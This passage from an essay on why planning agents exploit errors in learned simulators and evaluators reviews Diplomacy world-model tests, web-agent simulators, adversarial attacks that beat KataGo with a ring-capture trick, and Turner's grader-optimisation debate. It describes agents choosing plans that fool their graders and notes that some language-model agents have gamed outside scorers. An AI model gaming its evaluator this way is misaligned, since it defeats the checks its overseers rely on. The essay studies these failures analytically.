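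"Safe" still allows some loss, because a reversal counts only when both gaps exceed ε. If the simulator rates two policies almost equally, the agent may choose the worse one and lose up to 2ε. The guarantee also depends on the simulator's largest error in any state. If the simulator is completely wrong about a single action, δ is 1 and H shrinks to 1 + ε. A language model that simulates websites or customers almost certainly makes at least one such error.

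The paper's main theorem is that exploitability is nearly unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state, and changing these probabilities slightly changes both the policy's real value and its simulated value. If some small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, the simulator ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. This can't happen if the two values rise and fall together for every small change to every policy, and the paper proves that the simulator then ranks all policies correctly. The only other exception is when all policies are equally good in reality or in the simulation. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because each of these sets still allows small changes to every probability.

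However, the theorem does not establish how many pairs of policies the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Suppose that, at some policy, the direction of fastest improvement in the simulation is 10 degrees away from the real one. The simulator is then wrong about whether a small random change helps in about 6% of cases (10/180), so it is exploitable. But an agent that follows the simulated direction still improves in reality at 98% of the best possible rate. Reversals among mediocre policies may also have no effect on which policy ranks first.

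It also doesn't show how large the reversals are. The paper gives two examples of exploitable simulators, both with an effective horizon of 10 steps. One has δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66. The other is more accurate by this measure, with δ = 0.64, but its largest reversal is 4.35. The formula's upper limit is above 8.5 for both.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that chooses among sixteen fixed launch plans, because a finite list has no continuously adjustable parameters. The paper leaves this case open. It does show that reversals are not guaranteed in every finite set, using a task with three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly. That example gives no reason to expect reversals in a short list of plans.

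### What the other players will do

A launch simulator has to predict people, who make their own decisions while the agent's plan is under way. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A rules engine computes the exact result of any set of orders, so the researchers could check plans that nobody had played.

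The models received the current board and had to predict the next one. In one version of the task they saw every player's orders, and in the other they saw only the agent's. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples, and prompted two closed models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. Qwen3-8B predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it saw all the orders and 20.8% of the time when it saw only the agent's. With sixteen times as much training data, its accuracy rose to 93.8% with all the orders but only to 24.4% with the agent's alone. In the movement phases, where the players' orders collide, the model trained on the larger set was right 87.7% of the time with all the orders and 1.9% of the time with only the agent's.

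The model had learned the rules of the game from records but not what the opponents would do. Larger models and longer game histories helped little. In a separate set of games with negotiation, a trained model's accuracy stayed at about 18% when it was shown the agent's messages, although nearly half of those examples contained no message.

Errors accumulated much faster when the opponents' orders were missing. Qwen3-8B predicted five steps, starting each from its own previous prediction. On a 100-point measure that compares boards unit by unit, it scored 94.1 when it saw all the orders and 55.4 when it saw only the agent's. When it received the true board before the fifth step, it scored 97.9 with all the orders and 86.5 with only the agent's.

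### Replaying imagined plans

To test whole plans, Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases inside each simulator, then replayed its orders in the real engine. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet, an older program that imitates human players, chose the agent's orders and controlled the six opponents. When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games.

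| Simulator | All orders known: in simulation | All orders known: replayed | Own orders only: in simulation | Own orders only: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 18.2% | 34.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 41.0% | 41.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When the simulators were given only the agent's orders, they overestimated its success, and even the best predicted twice as many successes as occurred in the replay. GPT-6-Luna's low predicted success rate when given all orders is partly an artefact, because many of its simulated games reached impossible board positions, which counted as failures.

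The opponents always respond to a given board in the same way, so plans from a perfect simulator would have repeated the real games move for move and succeeded 65.0% of the time. The shortfall therefore comes from the simulators' errors. Open-loop planning also contributed, because the replayed agent kept to its orders even when the real board no longer matched the simulated one.

DipNet chose its orders in this test without searching over simulated results, so selection did not cause the simulators' optimism. The missing fireballs suggest a possible cause. All the models in the study gave only their single most likely prediction. Suppose a plan leaves Munich undefended to capture Warsaw, and an opponent attacks Munich 40% of the time. A simulator that always predicts the most likely board shows no attack, so the plan appears to gain one centre for certain, while its real average gain is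 0.6. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible opponents' orders for this sort of reason, but they did not test whether that removes the optimism.

In a further experiment, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders before each movement phase, Qwen3-1.7B predicted the board that would follow from each, and the agent carried out the set with the best predicted board. When the model was given the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more supply centres with more candidates. With the largest training set and ten candidates, it did almost as well as an agent that used the real engine to choose. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, extra candidates added almost no supply centres. The researchers then tried up to 32 candidates. The predicted gain of the chosen set kept growing but its real gain did not, which is the optimizer's curse with the simulator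 as the source of error.

Another of the study's tests helps explain why selection failed. To compare two sets of orders fairly, a simulator should hold the opponents' orders fixed, since opponents decide without seeing the agent's orders. The researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next board in the game engine. Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time when it had to predict the opponents' orders, compared with 29.4% when it was given them. If a model predicts different opponent orders for each candidate, some candidates will face easier opposition by accident, and choosing the best predicted board favours those candidates. An agent could remove this noise by using one set of predicted opponent orders for all candidates, but that prediction might still be wrong.

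Only the version with hidden orders resembles real planning, because players don't see their opponents' orders in advance. Human opponents might be harder to predict than DipNet, which never adapts to the agent.

The study's other test case was Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. No engine can show what would have happened after a different trade, so the researchers could test predictions but not plans. They compared forecasting the price 24 hours ahead in one step with predicting it hour by hour. Given only the agent's trades, Qwen3-8B predicted the direction of the price correctly 59.0% of the time in one step and 57.0% hour by hour, even though the hourly version also received the real trading activity along the way. With 500 test cases, a two-point gap could be chance, but both trained models did worse hour by hour, with or without the other traders' orders. An agent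 that needs to know only the final outcome may do better to predict it directly.

### Learning from imagined games

The same optimistic simulators produced useful training data. Ni and colleagues trained new Diplomacy players to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Some of these games were played in the engine, and Qwen3-1.7B simulated the others without the opponents' orders. Each new player then played 200 real games.

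| Training games | Games in which the player kept its supply centres |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding 1,000 more real games. With 200 games, differences of a few points could be chance, but the average number of supply centres shows the same pattern. Starting from the trained simulator rather than the original Qwen3-1.7B helped even more. With 1,000 real games added, that player reached 59.5%, close to DipNet's 61.0%.

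Training relied much less on the simulator's evaluations than the failed plans did. DipNet chose all the orders that the new players copied, and its orders are reasonable on almost any board. The simulator supplied the boards and determined which games counted as successes. It overestimated success here too, passing 72.5% of its games, while the engine passed 62.9% of real games from the same starting positions. But this filter removed only about a quarter of the games, so it applied little search pressure. The Doom controller, by contrast, learned all of its behaviour by maximising the simulated score.

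### Websites and software

Web pages are easier to predict than opponents, since a shop's site responds to a click in much the same way every time. WebDreamer, which simulates the result of each candidate click, benefited from this predictability. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, Gu and colleagues report that it completed 23.6%, compared with 17.6% for a reactive agent. A tree search that visited the real pages completed 26.2% but took about four times as long. Simulation therefore achieved about 70% of the tree search's improvement over the reactive agent.

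WebDreamer gets these results while simulating only one step ahead. Its design allows simulations of any length, but Gu and colleagues found that one step worked best. The agent re-plans from each page that actually loads, so errors in one prediction never feed into the next. However, it can't foresee a dead end five pages away, except through the critic's general assessment of whether a page leads toward the goal.

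The quality of the simulator matters even when the agent simulates only one step. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator, used without further training, the agent completed 17.2% of the tasks, no better than the reactive agent. After the same model was trained on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the agent completed 21.9%.

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on short and long predictions about websites and desktop software in *R-WoM*. In the short test, the model saw a screen and an action and chose which of two similar screens would come next. Three models, the best of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were right 77% to 86% of the time. In the long test, the model wrote out the full procedure for a task, and another language model judged that only 50% to 65% of these procedures matched a reference procedure. In one example, an agent had to insert a screenshot into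 a document at the cursor. The agent without a tutorial lost track of the cursor's position and got stuck, while the agent with one used the program's "Insert Image" command.

Guessing would score 50% on the short test and close to nothing on the long one, so the percentages aren't comparable and the drop between them doesn't measure compounding error. The long-test results are all multiples of five, which suggests there may have been as few as 20 tasks. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

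When the models could consult tutorials for the software, 85% to 95% of their procedures matched the reference procedures, which also came from tutorials, so the test was close to open-book. Still, the result suggests that the models had mostly lacked particular facts, such as which menu contains a command, and could follow a long procedure once they had them. Mei and colleagues' full agent looks up tutorials before simulating, then ranks the simulated outcomes against each other instead of scoring each one separately. It completed up to 23% more tasks than comparable agents on one benchmark and up to 16% more on another, with the clearest advantage in longer simulations.

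Neither remedy transfers easily to the bicycle light. The launch agent can stop after each step to look at the real result, but by the time the first orders come in, it has already paid the factory's deposit. The refunds that would reveal a bad plan come two months after that, so it has to simulate at least that far ahead. A tutorial could tell it about the customs certificate, but not what buyers, reviewers and a rival firm will do in the same weeks. In Diplomacy, the models could not learn to predict such choices from records.

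## How far can real feedback correct the evaluator?

In the robot and Diplomacy experiments, the evaluator stayed the same while a planner searched against it. Go and chess programs also search against a learned evaluator, but the results of finished games keep correcting it. These programs play far better than any person, which is the best evidence that exploiting an evaluator's errors need not permanently limit planning.

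### Learning from finished games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains in much the same way (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value function estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose a move. Training then shifts the policy towards the moves the search explored most, and the value function towards the actual result of the game.

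The rules of Go are exact, so the program's simulator can compute without error which position follows from any sequence of moves and who has won at the end. The value function does make errors, but the search exposes many of them. Suppose the value function gives a certain formation a 70% chance of winning when the true chance is 40%. The search will favour moves that lead to the formation, so it will appear in many self-play games, and the side that aimed for it will lose most of them. After 1,000 such games, the average result will probably lie within three percentage points of 40%, and training will lower the estimate, whereas a fixed reward model would not be corrected in this way.

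The policy also limits which errors the search can select. In AlphaZero, the search repeatedly tries the move with the highest value of

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N counts the visits to the current position, n counts the visits to this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, the best move so far has a probability of 30% and a value of 0.55, and the program assumes a value of 0.45 for any move it hasn't tried. The search will try a move with a probability of 10% after about five visits, but a move with a probability of 0.1% only after more than 10,000. If the value function badly overrates the result of some bizarre move, a search of ordinary size will probably never find out. The quantilizer also works by keeping choices close to ordinary proposals, but AlphaZero's policy changes during training, so the range of familiar moves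 shifts towards better ones.

Without search, KataGo's policy can compete with top professionals. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. Searching harder against a learned evaluator therefore improves KataGo, although it made the drawer robot fail.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from games against KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies.

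The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo played without search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The second adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

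The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, and human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then used the same trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's losses to the adversary fell slowly as it searched more. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Because the rules are exact, a deep enough search can find the capture before it happens. However, the policy may give the saving move such a low probability that the search reaches it too late.

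In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer suggests that rings of this kind are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, and that what it learns from ordinary fights between groups of stones doesn't carry over. Self-play corrects the errors that the program's own search runs into, but an opponent with a different style can expose others.

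Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already added, starts a small share of self-play games (initially 0.08%) from hand-made positions containing rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to beat them. The third was a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

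| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*. The defences worked against the attacks that the programs had trained on, and they made new attacks harder but not impossible. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight of the earlier adversaries. But it lost to new variants in which the ring was a different size or had different stones inside it, which a human player would find no harder to handle. One new adversary, which used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but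 only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and is then stopped from recapturing by a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions are the same whichever version of the rule applies. He suspects the network learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

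KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary games, where nobody is trying to lead it into such positions. These failures are of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial, and we can learn little from them about an agent that nobody is trying to fool. Suppose an advertising firm inflates its audience figures to get a higher score from the launch agent's critic. Real feedback can correct the critic once the agent has seen the trick, but KataGo's record suggests that a slightly different trick may still work.

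### Twenty steps, with and without checking

A language-model agent gets far less feedback on any one task than a Go program, which can learn from millions of games, but it can use tools to replace a predicted result with an observed one. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If its prediction was wrong, it loses only one attempt, not the whole plan.

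Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent carries out the plan without checking anything, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.9^20, or 12%. If it checks each step and can try it up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.1% of the time. The whole plan then has a 0.999^20, or 98%, chance of success, and the agent needs only about 22 tries on average.

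The 98% figure assumes that the tries at each step are independent and that the agent reliably detects failure. If its check misses half of the failures, the plan succeeds only 34% of the time. If the check is perfect but half of the failures come from a misunderstanding that recurs on every try, the plan succeeds 36% of the time. Even in these cases, feedback roughly triples the 12% success rate of the unchecked plan.

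### Working programs and rejected papers

In 2026, agents do very well when a program can measure success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several projects in which agents outperformed human experts by making changes and measuring the result. In one, agents searched for settings that train a small language model faster, and a program scored each attempt by training speed and model quality.

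Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also handle research that no program can score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

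The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. They often met technical obstacles and overcame all but one, a bug in the agent software that the researchers had to fix. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Engineering problems suit an agent that checks its work, because a program that crashes usually does so within minutes and leaves an error message.

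The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Weak experiments give real but unreliable feedback. If a quick test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops each idea after one failed test will discard three sound ideas in a row about a third of the time. The agents tried and dropped their most ambitious ideas first, so they ended up with the least interesting ones.

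The agents rejected good plans too readily, which is almost the opposite of exploiting an evaluator's errors. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make the papers look better.

The agents also had AI reviewers as learned critics. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same approach. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient. Correct criticism of a bad plan is of little use if the agent can't come up with a better one or doesn't try to. It is also unclear how good these critics were, because both papers deserved rejection and a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

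Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. I would not read the result as a fixed limit on agents, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. But the result does distinguish feedback on whether an experiment runs, which the agents had at every stage, from feedback on whether it was worth running, which they got only at the end.

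### Testing what the evaluator likes best

Some research has a measurable result, but measuring it for every proposal costs too much. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the way small language models learn, such as changes to the architecture or the optimiser. A proposal's true value is how much better the resulting model predicts text. A real test cost about $200 and took under two hours on average. Training the proposing model required scores for about 25,000 proposals, so nearly all the scores had to come from an evaluator, GPT-6-Sol, which read the records of real experiments and predicted the gain from each proposal.

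At three points during training, they ran real tests on the 31 to 38 proposals that the evaluator then rated among the highest, and added the results to its records. A comparison run used only the original records.

With fixed records, the evaluator got worse as training went on. Given two new proposals for the same task, it picked the better one 72% of the time early in training and 37% at the end, worse than guessing. With updated records, it was still right 61% of the time at the end. The proposing models in the two runs had diverged by then, so the researchers also had the evaluator score the same proposals with each set of records. Three quarters of the way through training, it ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the fixed records and 61% with the updated ones.

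Real tests corrected the evaluator's error about one proposed change to NanoChat, a model family. The change altered how much text a model reads between updates. The evaluator had no record of it and predicted an improvement, but the change makes the models worse. In the run with fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that used the change rose from about 30% to 79%. In the other run, the first round of real tests included seven such proposals, and five made the models worse. The evaluator then rated the change lower, and its share fell to 8%.

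The choice of what to test also mattered. Each of the following runs used 200 real experiments, 100 of them done before training began.

| Source of the other 100 experiments | Average gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|
| Current proposals that the evaluator rated highest | 17.1 |
| Random additions to the starting records | 14.8 |
| Random current proposals | 10.8 |

The last run did badly partly because of a single misleading result. A randomly chosen change happened to help on the task where the researchers tested it. The evaluator then began to recommend the change for related models, and it spread to about half of the proposals for one family, where it did harm on average. A real outcome is correct for the case tested, but an evaluator can still generalise from it wrongly.

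Testing only the top-rated proposals corrects the evaluator's overestimates, but it never tests good ideas that the evaluator underrates. Similarly, the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues never returned to hypotheses they had dropped. The corrected evaluator was also far from accurate. About a third of the proposals it favoured during training were worse than their group's average, and 39% of the final proposals for conventional language models made the model worse. Even so, the trained model's proposals gained 17.1 on average, compared with 6.2 for those of GPT-6-Sol with 300 real records to read. Labelling the planner's own movements had similarly helped the drawer robot.

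An agent can also learn from outcomes to judge its own plans. In a method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, propose, the agent writes down what it expects to happen and a probability q that its plan will succeed. When the task is over, training applies a penalty of

(q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a certain kind of plan works 30% of the time, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is 0.21. At q = 0.9 it is 0.57. An agent that is overconfident about the plans it prefers will carry them out, fail and pay for the overconfidence. The paper reports better results than other training methods on search tasks and mathematics, which are areas where the correct answer is known.

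### When the outcome comes too late

The launch agent can use some of this. It can test an advertisement on a few hundred people, check that a payment went through, and ask the factory for a sample before ordering thousands of lights. But other steps allow only one try, because the agent cannot take back a deposit paid to the factory or an email sent to every customer. If five of the twenty steps in the earlier calculation are irreversible, the chance of success falls from 98% to 58%, even if the agent detects every failure.

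Slow outcomes cause a different problem because they force the agent to rely on early signs. It has to decide on a second production run before the refunds come in, for example, so it might go by the number of pre-orders. Choosing plans for their high pre-orders then favours those whose pre-orders most overstate lasting sales. Real feedback on pre-orders doesn't correct this, however accurate it is.

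Some outcomes never reach the agent. If disappointed customers don't complain but buy from another firm next time, the agent will record a success, and training on that record will make its critic more confident in a bad plan. A launch also doesn't show how the fifteen rejected plans would have turned out, so the agent can't tell from its records whether it rejected a better one.

Finally, many ambitious plans happen only once. Lin and colleagues collected their 200 real results in about two weeks of machine time. A firm that launches four products a year would need 50 years to collect as many, and the early results would become useless long before then because buyers and competitors would have changed. Experience with smaller launches helps only as far as large launches resemble them. It is even harder to learn from a plan that other people would want to stop, for example because it is dangerous,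 since a failed first attempt may alert them and prevent a second.

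## Would a capable agent avoid fooling its own evaluator?

When real outcomes come too late to correct an evaluator, an agent can still allow for the evaluator's weaknesses before it searches. For example, a person who knows they overspend when hungry can shop after lunch. In three posts from 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a capable agent would do something similar on its own, as long as it wants good outcomes and not just high scores. If he is right, exploiting an evaluator's errors is a mistake that agents will tend to stop making as they become more capable.

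### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

Turner imagines an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. In one design, an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers train the actor to aim for the highest grade it can get.

Suppose the best honest plan, a synthetic diamond factory, would make a million diamonds, and the grader predicts this correctly. Another plan would make none, but its description contains an argument so persuasive that the grader predicts a billion. An actor whose goal is a high grade will choose the second plan, even if it knows the plan makes no diamonds. A more capable actor finds more plans of this kind, so the grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

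He calls this grader optimisation, which is narrower than using a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser, because he wants to have fun. He would be one if his only aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. The argument doesn't require the actor to tamper with the grader's hardware, and the grader can be a calculation inside the agent itself.

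An agent that wants diamonds can use the same flawed grader and still behave differently. It may pick a bad plan by accident, but it has a reason to drop the plan if it finds evidence that the plan makes no diamonds. Turner's third post, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. She finds the gym teacher attractive, so she overrates plans that involve him. This gives her son a reason to spend more time near the gym teacher only if he cares about her judgement rather than the work itself.

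### Choosing how to search

Turner also objects to a second design, in which the agent considers every possible sequence of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Even an agent that wants diamonds would do badly this way. Those sequences include the ones its evaluator overrates most, so the optimizer's curse would be as strong as it can be.

But an agent that can predict the results of its actions can also predict the results of its own thinking. Turner describes an agent choosing how to spend its planning time. It could examine plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into believing that the simulation produces diamonds, or it could look for better ways to synthesise diamonds. It predicts that the first search would lead to few real diamonds, so it chooses the second. Its grader doesn't have to detect every trick, because the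 agent avoids searches in which it expects to be tricked.

How much this helps depends on what the agent knows about its own evaluator. In the invented example from earlier, one plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw that adds at least 100 points to its score, and an agent that picks the best of 10,000 plans gets an expected true value of about 0. If the agent knows only how common the flaw is, it does best to stop after about 140 plans, which gives an expected true value of 1.6. If it also knows that the flaw adds at least 100 points, it can reject every plan with an implausibly high score and search all 10,000, which raises the expected true value to 2.7. But if it wrongly believes that only one plan in 100,000 triggers the flaw, and doesn't know how many points the flaw adds, it will search about 7,000 plans and again get an expected true value of about 0.

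Vivek Hebbar, whose comment Turner quotes in an appendix, explains the same idea differently. He supposes that the agent's evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal measure of value. The agent uses it to rate the plan of searching very widely and carrying out whatever the evaluator rates highest. The evaluator can predict that such a search would turn up plans it overrates, so it gives the search a low rating. By the same reasoning, it would give a high rating to replacing itself with a more accurate evaluator. Turner doubts that people have an ideal measure of value, but he agrees that the agent would behave this way.

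Hebbar's account works only for errors that the evaluator can anticipate. A critic that overrates every pre-order campaign may predict that some of its ratings are wrong, but it won't predict that a wide search will end in an overrated pre-order campaign. It would rate that campaign as a good plan.

Turner also sketched what he calls a preliminary planning program for such an agent. It starts from a plan to do nothing. A generative model suggests five changes, and the agent adopts the first one predicted to lead to more diamonds, then asks for five more. It stops when none of the five is an improvement. This is still a mild search for higher scores. If each changed plan's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the agent would finish at about the 90th percentile on average, the same as best-of-9. In practice each change builds on the last, so a long series of them could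 still take the plan far from any that the evaluator has scored correctly.

### Why bad goals don't change the argument

The argument works for any goal that concerns the world, whether or not people would approve of it. An agent that wants to embezzle money gains nothing from a scheme that it wrongly predicts will succeed. Like the diamond maker, it has reason to learn where its forecasts go wrong and to avoid searches that exploit those errors. Wasted plans hinder the agent's own goal, so if it can notice and reduce this waste, we should expect it to do so.

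However, an agent may have a reason to avoid errors and still be unable to avoid them. Investors have good reason not to overpay for companies and know about the problem, yet many still overpay. The argument also doesn't apply to agents whose goal is the score itself, because a plan that fools the scorer achieves that goal. Some language-model agents have gamed outside scorers in tests.

### Replies to Turner

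One reply to Turner's posts from other alignment researchers was that planning is too useful to give up. People who build AI systems will generate several plans and pick the best, or use tree search, because these methods work and nobody has a safe substitute. Turner answered that he objects to designs that need a correct grade for every plan the agent could come up with, not to planning itself. He also said that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

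A related reply was that an agent that searches as hard as it can might outcompete a cautious agent built by another developer. Turner expected the reverse, because an agent that searches everything must also spend effort defending its evaluator against the worst plans it finds. The experiments give each side some support. The drawer robot did far worse when it searched hard against a learned critic, as Turner would expect, but KataGo, which has exact rules and a critic corrected by millions of finished games, plays much better with more search.

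Another objection concerned the number of plans. Turner says he rarely considers more than about three plans at a time, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that produce them. One critic replied that those three plans are not random, so the selection has only moved into the generator. The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose training has taught a model to write, at the first attempt, the kind of plan that an evaluator would have picked out of 1,000 ordinary drafts. An agent that uses the same evaluator to choose the best of three such plans is under the same search pressure as one that chooses the best of 3,000 ordinary drafts.

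Three plans may be fairly safe if the generator learned its habits from real outcomes. If it learned them from an evaluator's scores, its proposals already contain the evaluator's errors. The same critic granted that an agent could improve safety for a while by keeping to plans similar to those people have already tried. But people will eventually want new plans, and then the agent will have to rely on its predictions again.

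### Whose mistake is it?

The most persistent disagreement was about the word "error". Critics argued that developers can instil the wrong values as easily as they can build the wrong grader. The mother's son might learn to value difficult challenges instead of hard work, and take harder and harder courses while his grades fall. In the diamond case, a developer might mistake a picture of a pile of diamonds for a real one and reward the agent for it. The agent might then learn to value pictures of diamonds, or it might learn to value pretty, transparent stones and fill the universe with quartz.

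Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. His third post treats a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets might reach for one when they see it, plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. Without the last habit, they would still like sweets and still get them. But when an agent searches for plans that its grader rates highly, a single large error can be enough to mislead it, because the agent may pick the one plan that the grader badly overrates.

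This convinces me that an agent that loses one of its thousand diamond-related habits will still make diamonds. But the critics were worried about agents that learn the wrong values, such as one that learns to value quartz and then competently makes quartz.

In one critic's example, it is hard to tell the two cases apart. An AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. With a huge number of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so the AI thinks hard about how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, which its training never settled. The designers might say it is looking for a loophole in the concept of a diamond, but the AI could equally well call this clever engineering.

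In a footnote to the same post, Turner answers that a difference in values is not an optimizer's curse. If a parent likes latte and the child likes mocha, the child isn't looking for the drinks that the parent would most overrate or most dislike. Turner accepts that the plans of an AI that wants paperclips will be systematically bad for people, but he attributes this to the AI taking resources people need.

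This dispute matters less than it seems to for whether evaluator errors limit what an agent can do, because both sides agree that an agent can have reason to avoid plans that fail by its own standards. They disagree about whether it would also avoid plans that fail by ours. Turner's argument gives it no reason to do that unless its values are already close to ours, so an agent with different values would become more competent by avoiding its evaluator's errors, but no safer.

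### What happens as the agent gets smarter?

Turner addresses another objection in a dialogue with an imagined version of Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. Getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so the curse might return as the agent improves itself. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and won't carry out a self-improvement plan if it can predict that result. This again depends on the agent's prediction, and an agent that is about to think in new ways has no record of how its evaluator behaves when it thinks that way.

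A commenter on the post raised a different problem. The boy who works hard has habits that suit his school, and most of them would no longer apply if a pandemic closed the school and he moved to an island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. The commenter argues that he could still succeed by working out what those habits were for, adopting hard work as an explicit goal, and planning towards it. The commenter expects highly capable agents to do this with all their values and eventually to combine them into a single measure, which they then maximise. That measure might be quite unlike the original habits, and errors in it would matter just as they do in any other evaluator.

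Another commenter doubted that minds usually develop this way. Few children with values like "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon them as adults for one abstract principle, largely because those values steer them away from doing so. I think the first commenter is right about the pressure, though. Familiar habits are reliable because they have worked before, but ambitious plans tend to involve new situations, and the agent then has to fall back on explicit evaluation that nobody has tested in them.

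Human experience only partly supports Turner's picture. Most people never come across an idea that wrecks their judgement, but some join cults or lose their savings in a bubble, even though they choose what to think about in the way he describes. One critic argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search about as widely as a society does, and so would encounter dangerous ideas about as often. Turner granted that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but added that in most of these cases somebody else had worked to make the idea persuasive.

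### Searching afresh and answering from habit

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, distinguishes between direct and amortised optimisation, which helps to place current language models in this debate. In direct optimisation, a system searches afresh for a good answer to each problem, scoring candidates as it goes. In amortised optimisation, most of the optimisation happens during training, and the system then answers from what it has learned. Go programs such as KataGo do both. KataGo's policy proposes a move in a single pass through the network, which is amortised, and its tree search is direct.

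A direct search that runs longer considers more candidates, so it selects more strongly for the evaluator's errors. A policy that answers in one pass has no search to extend, so its errors stay as they were when training ended, though they can still be serious if a flawed critic supplied the training signal.

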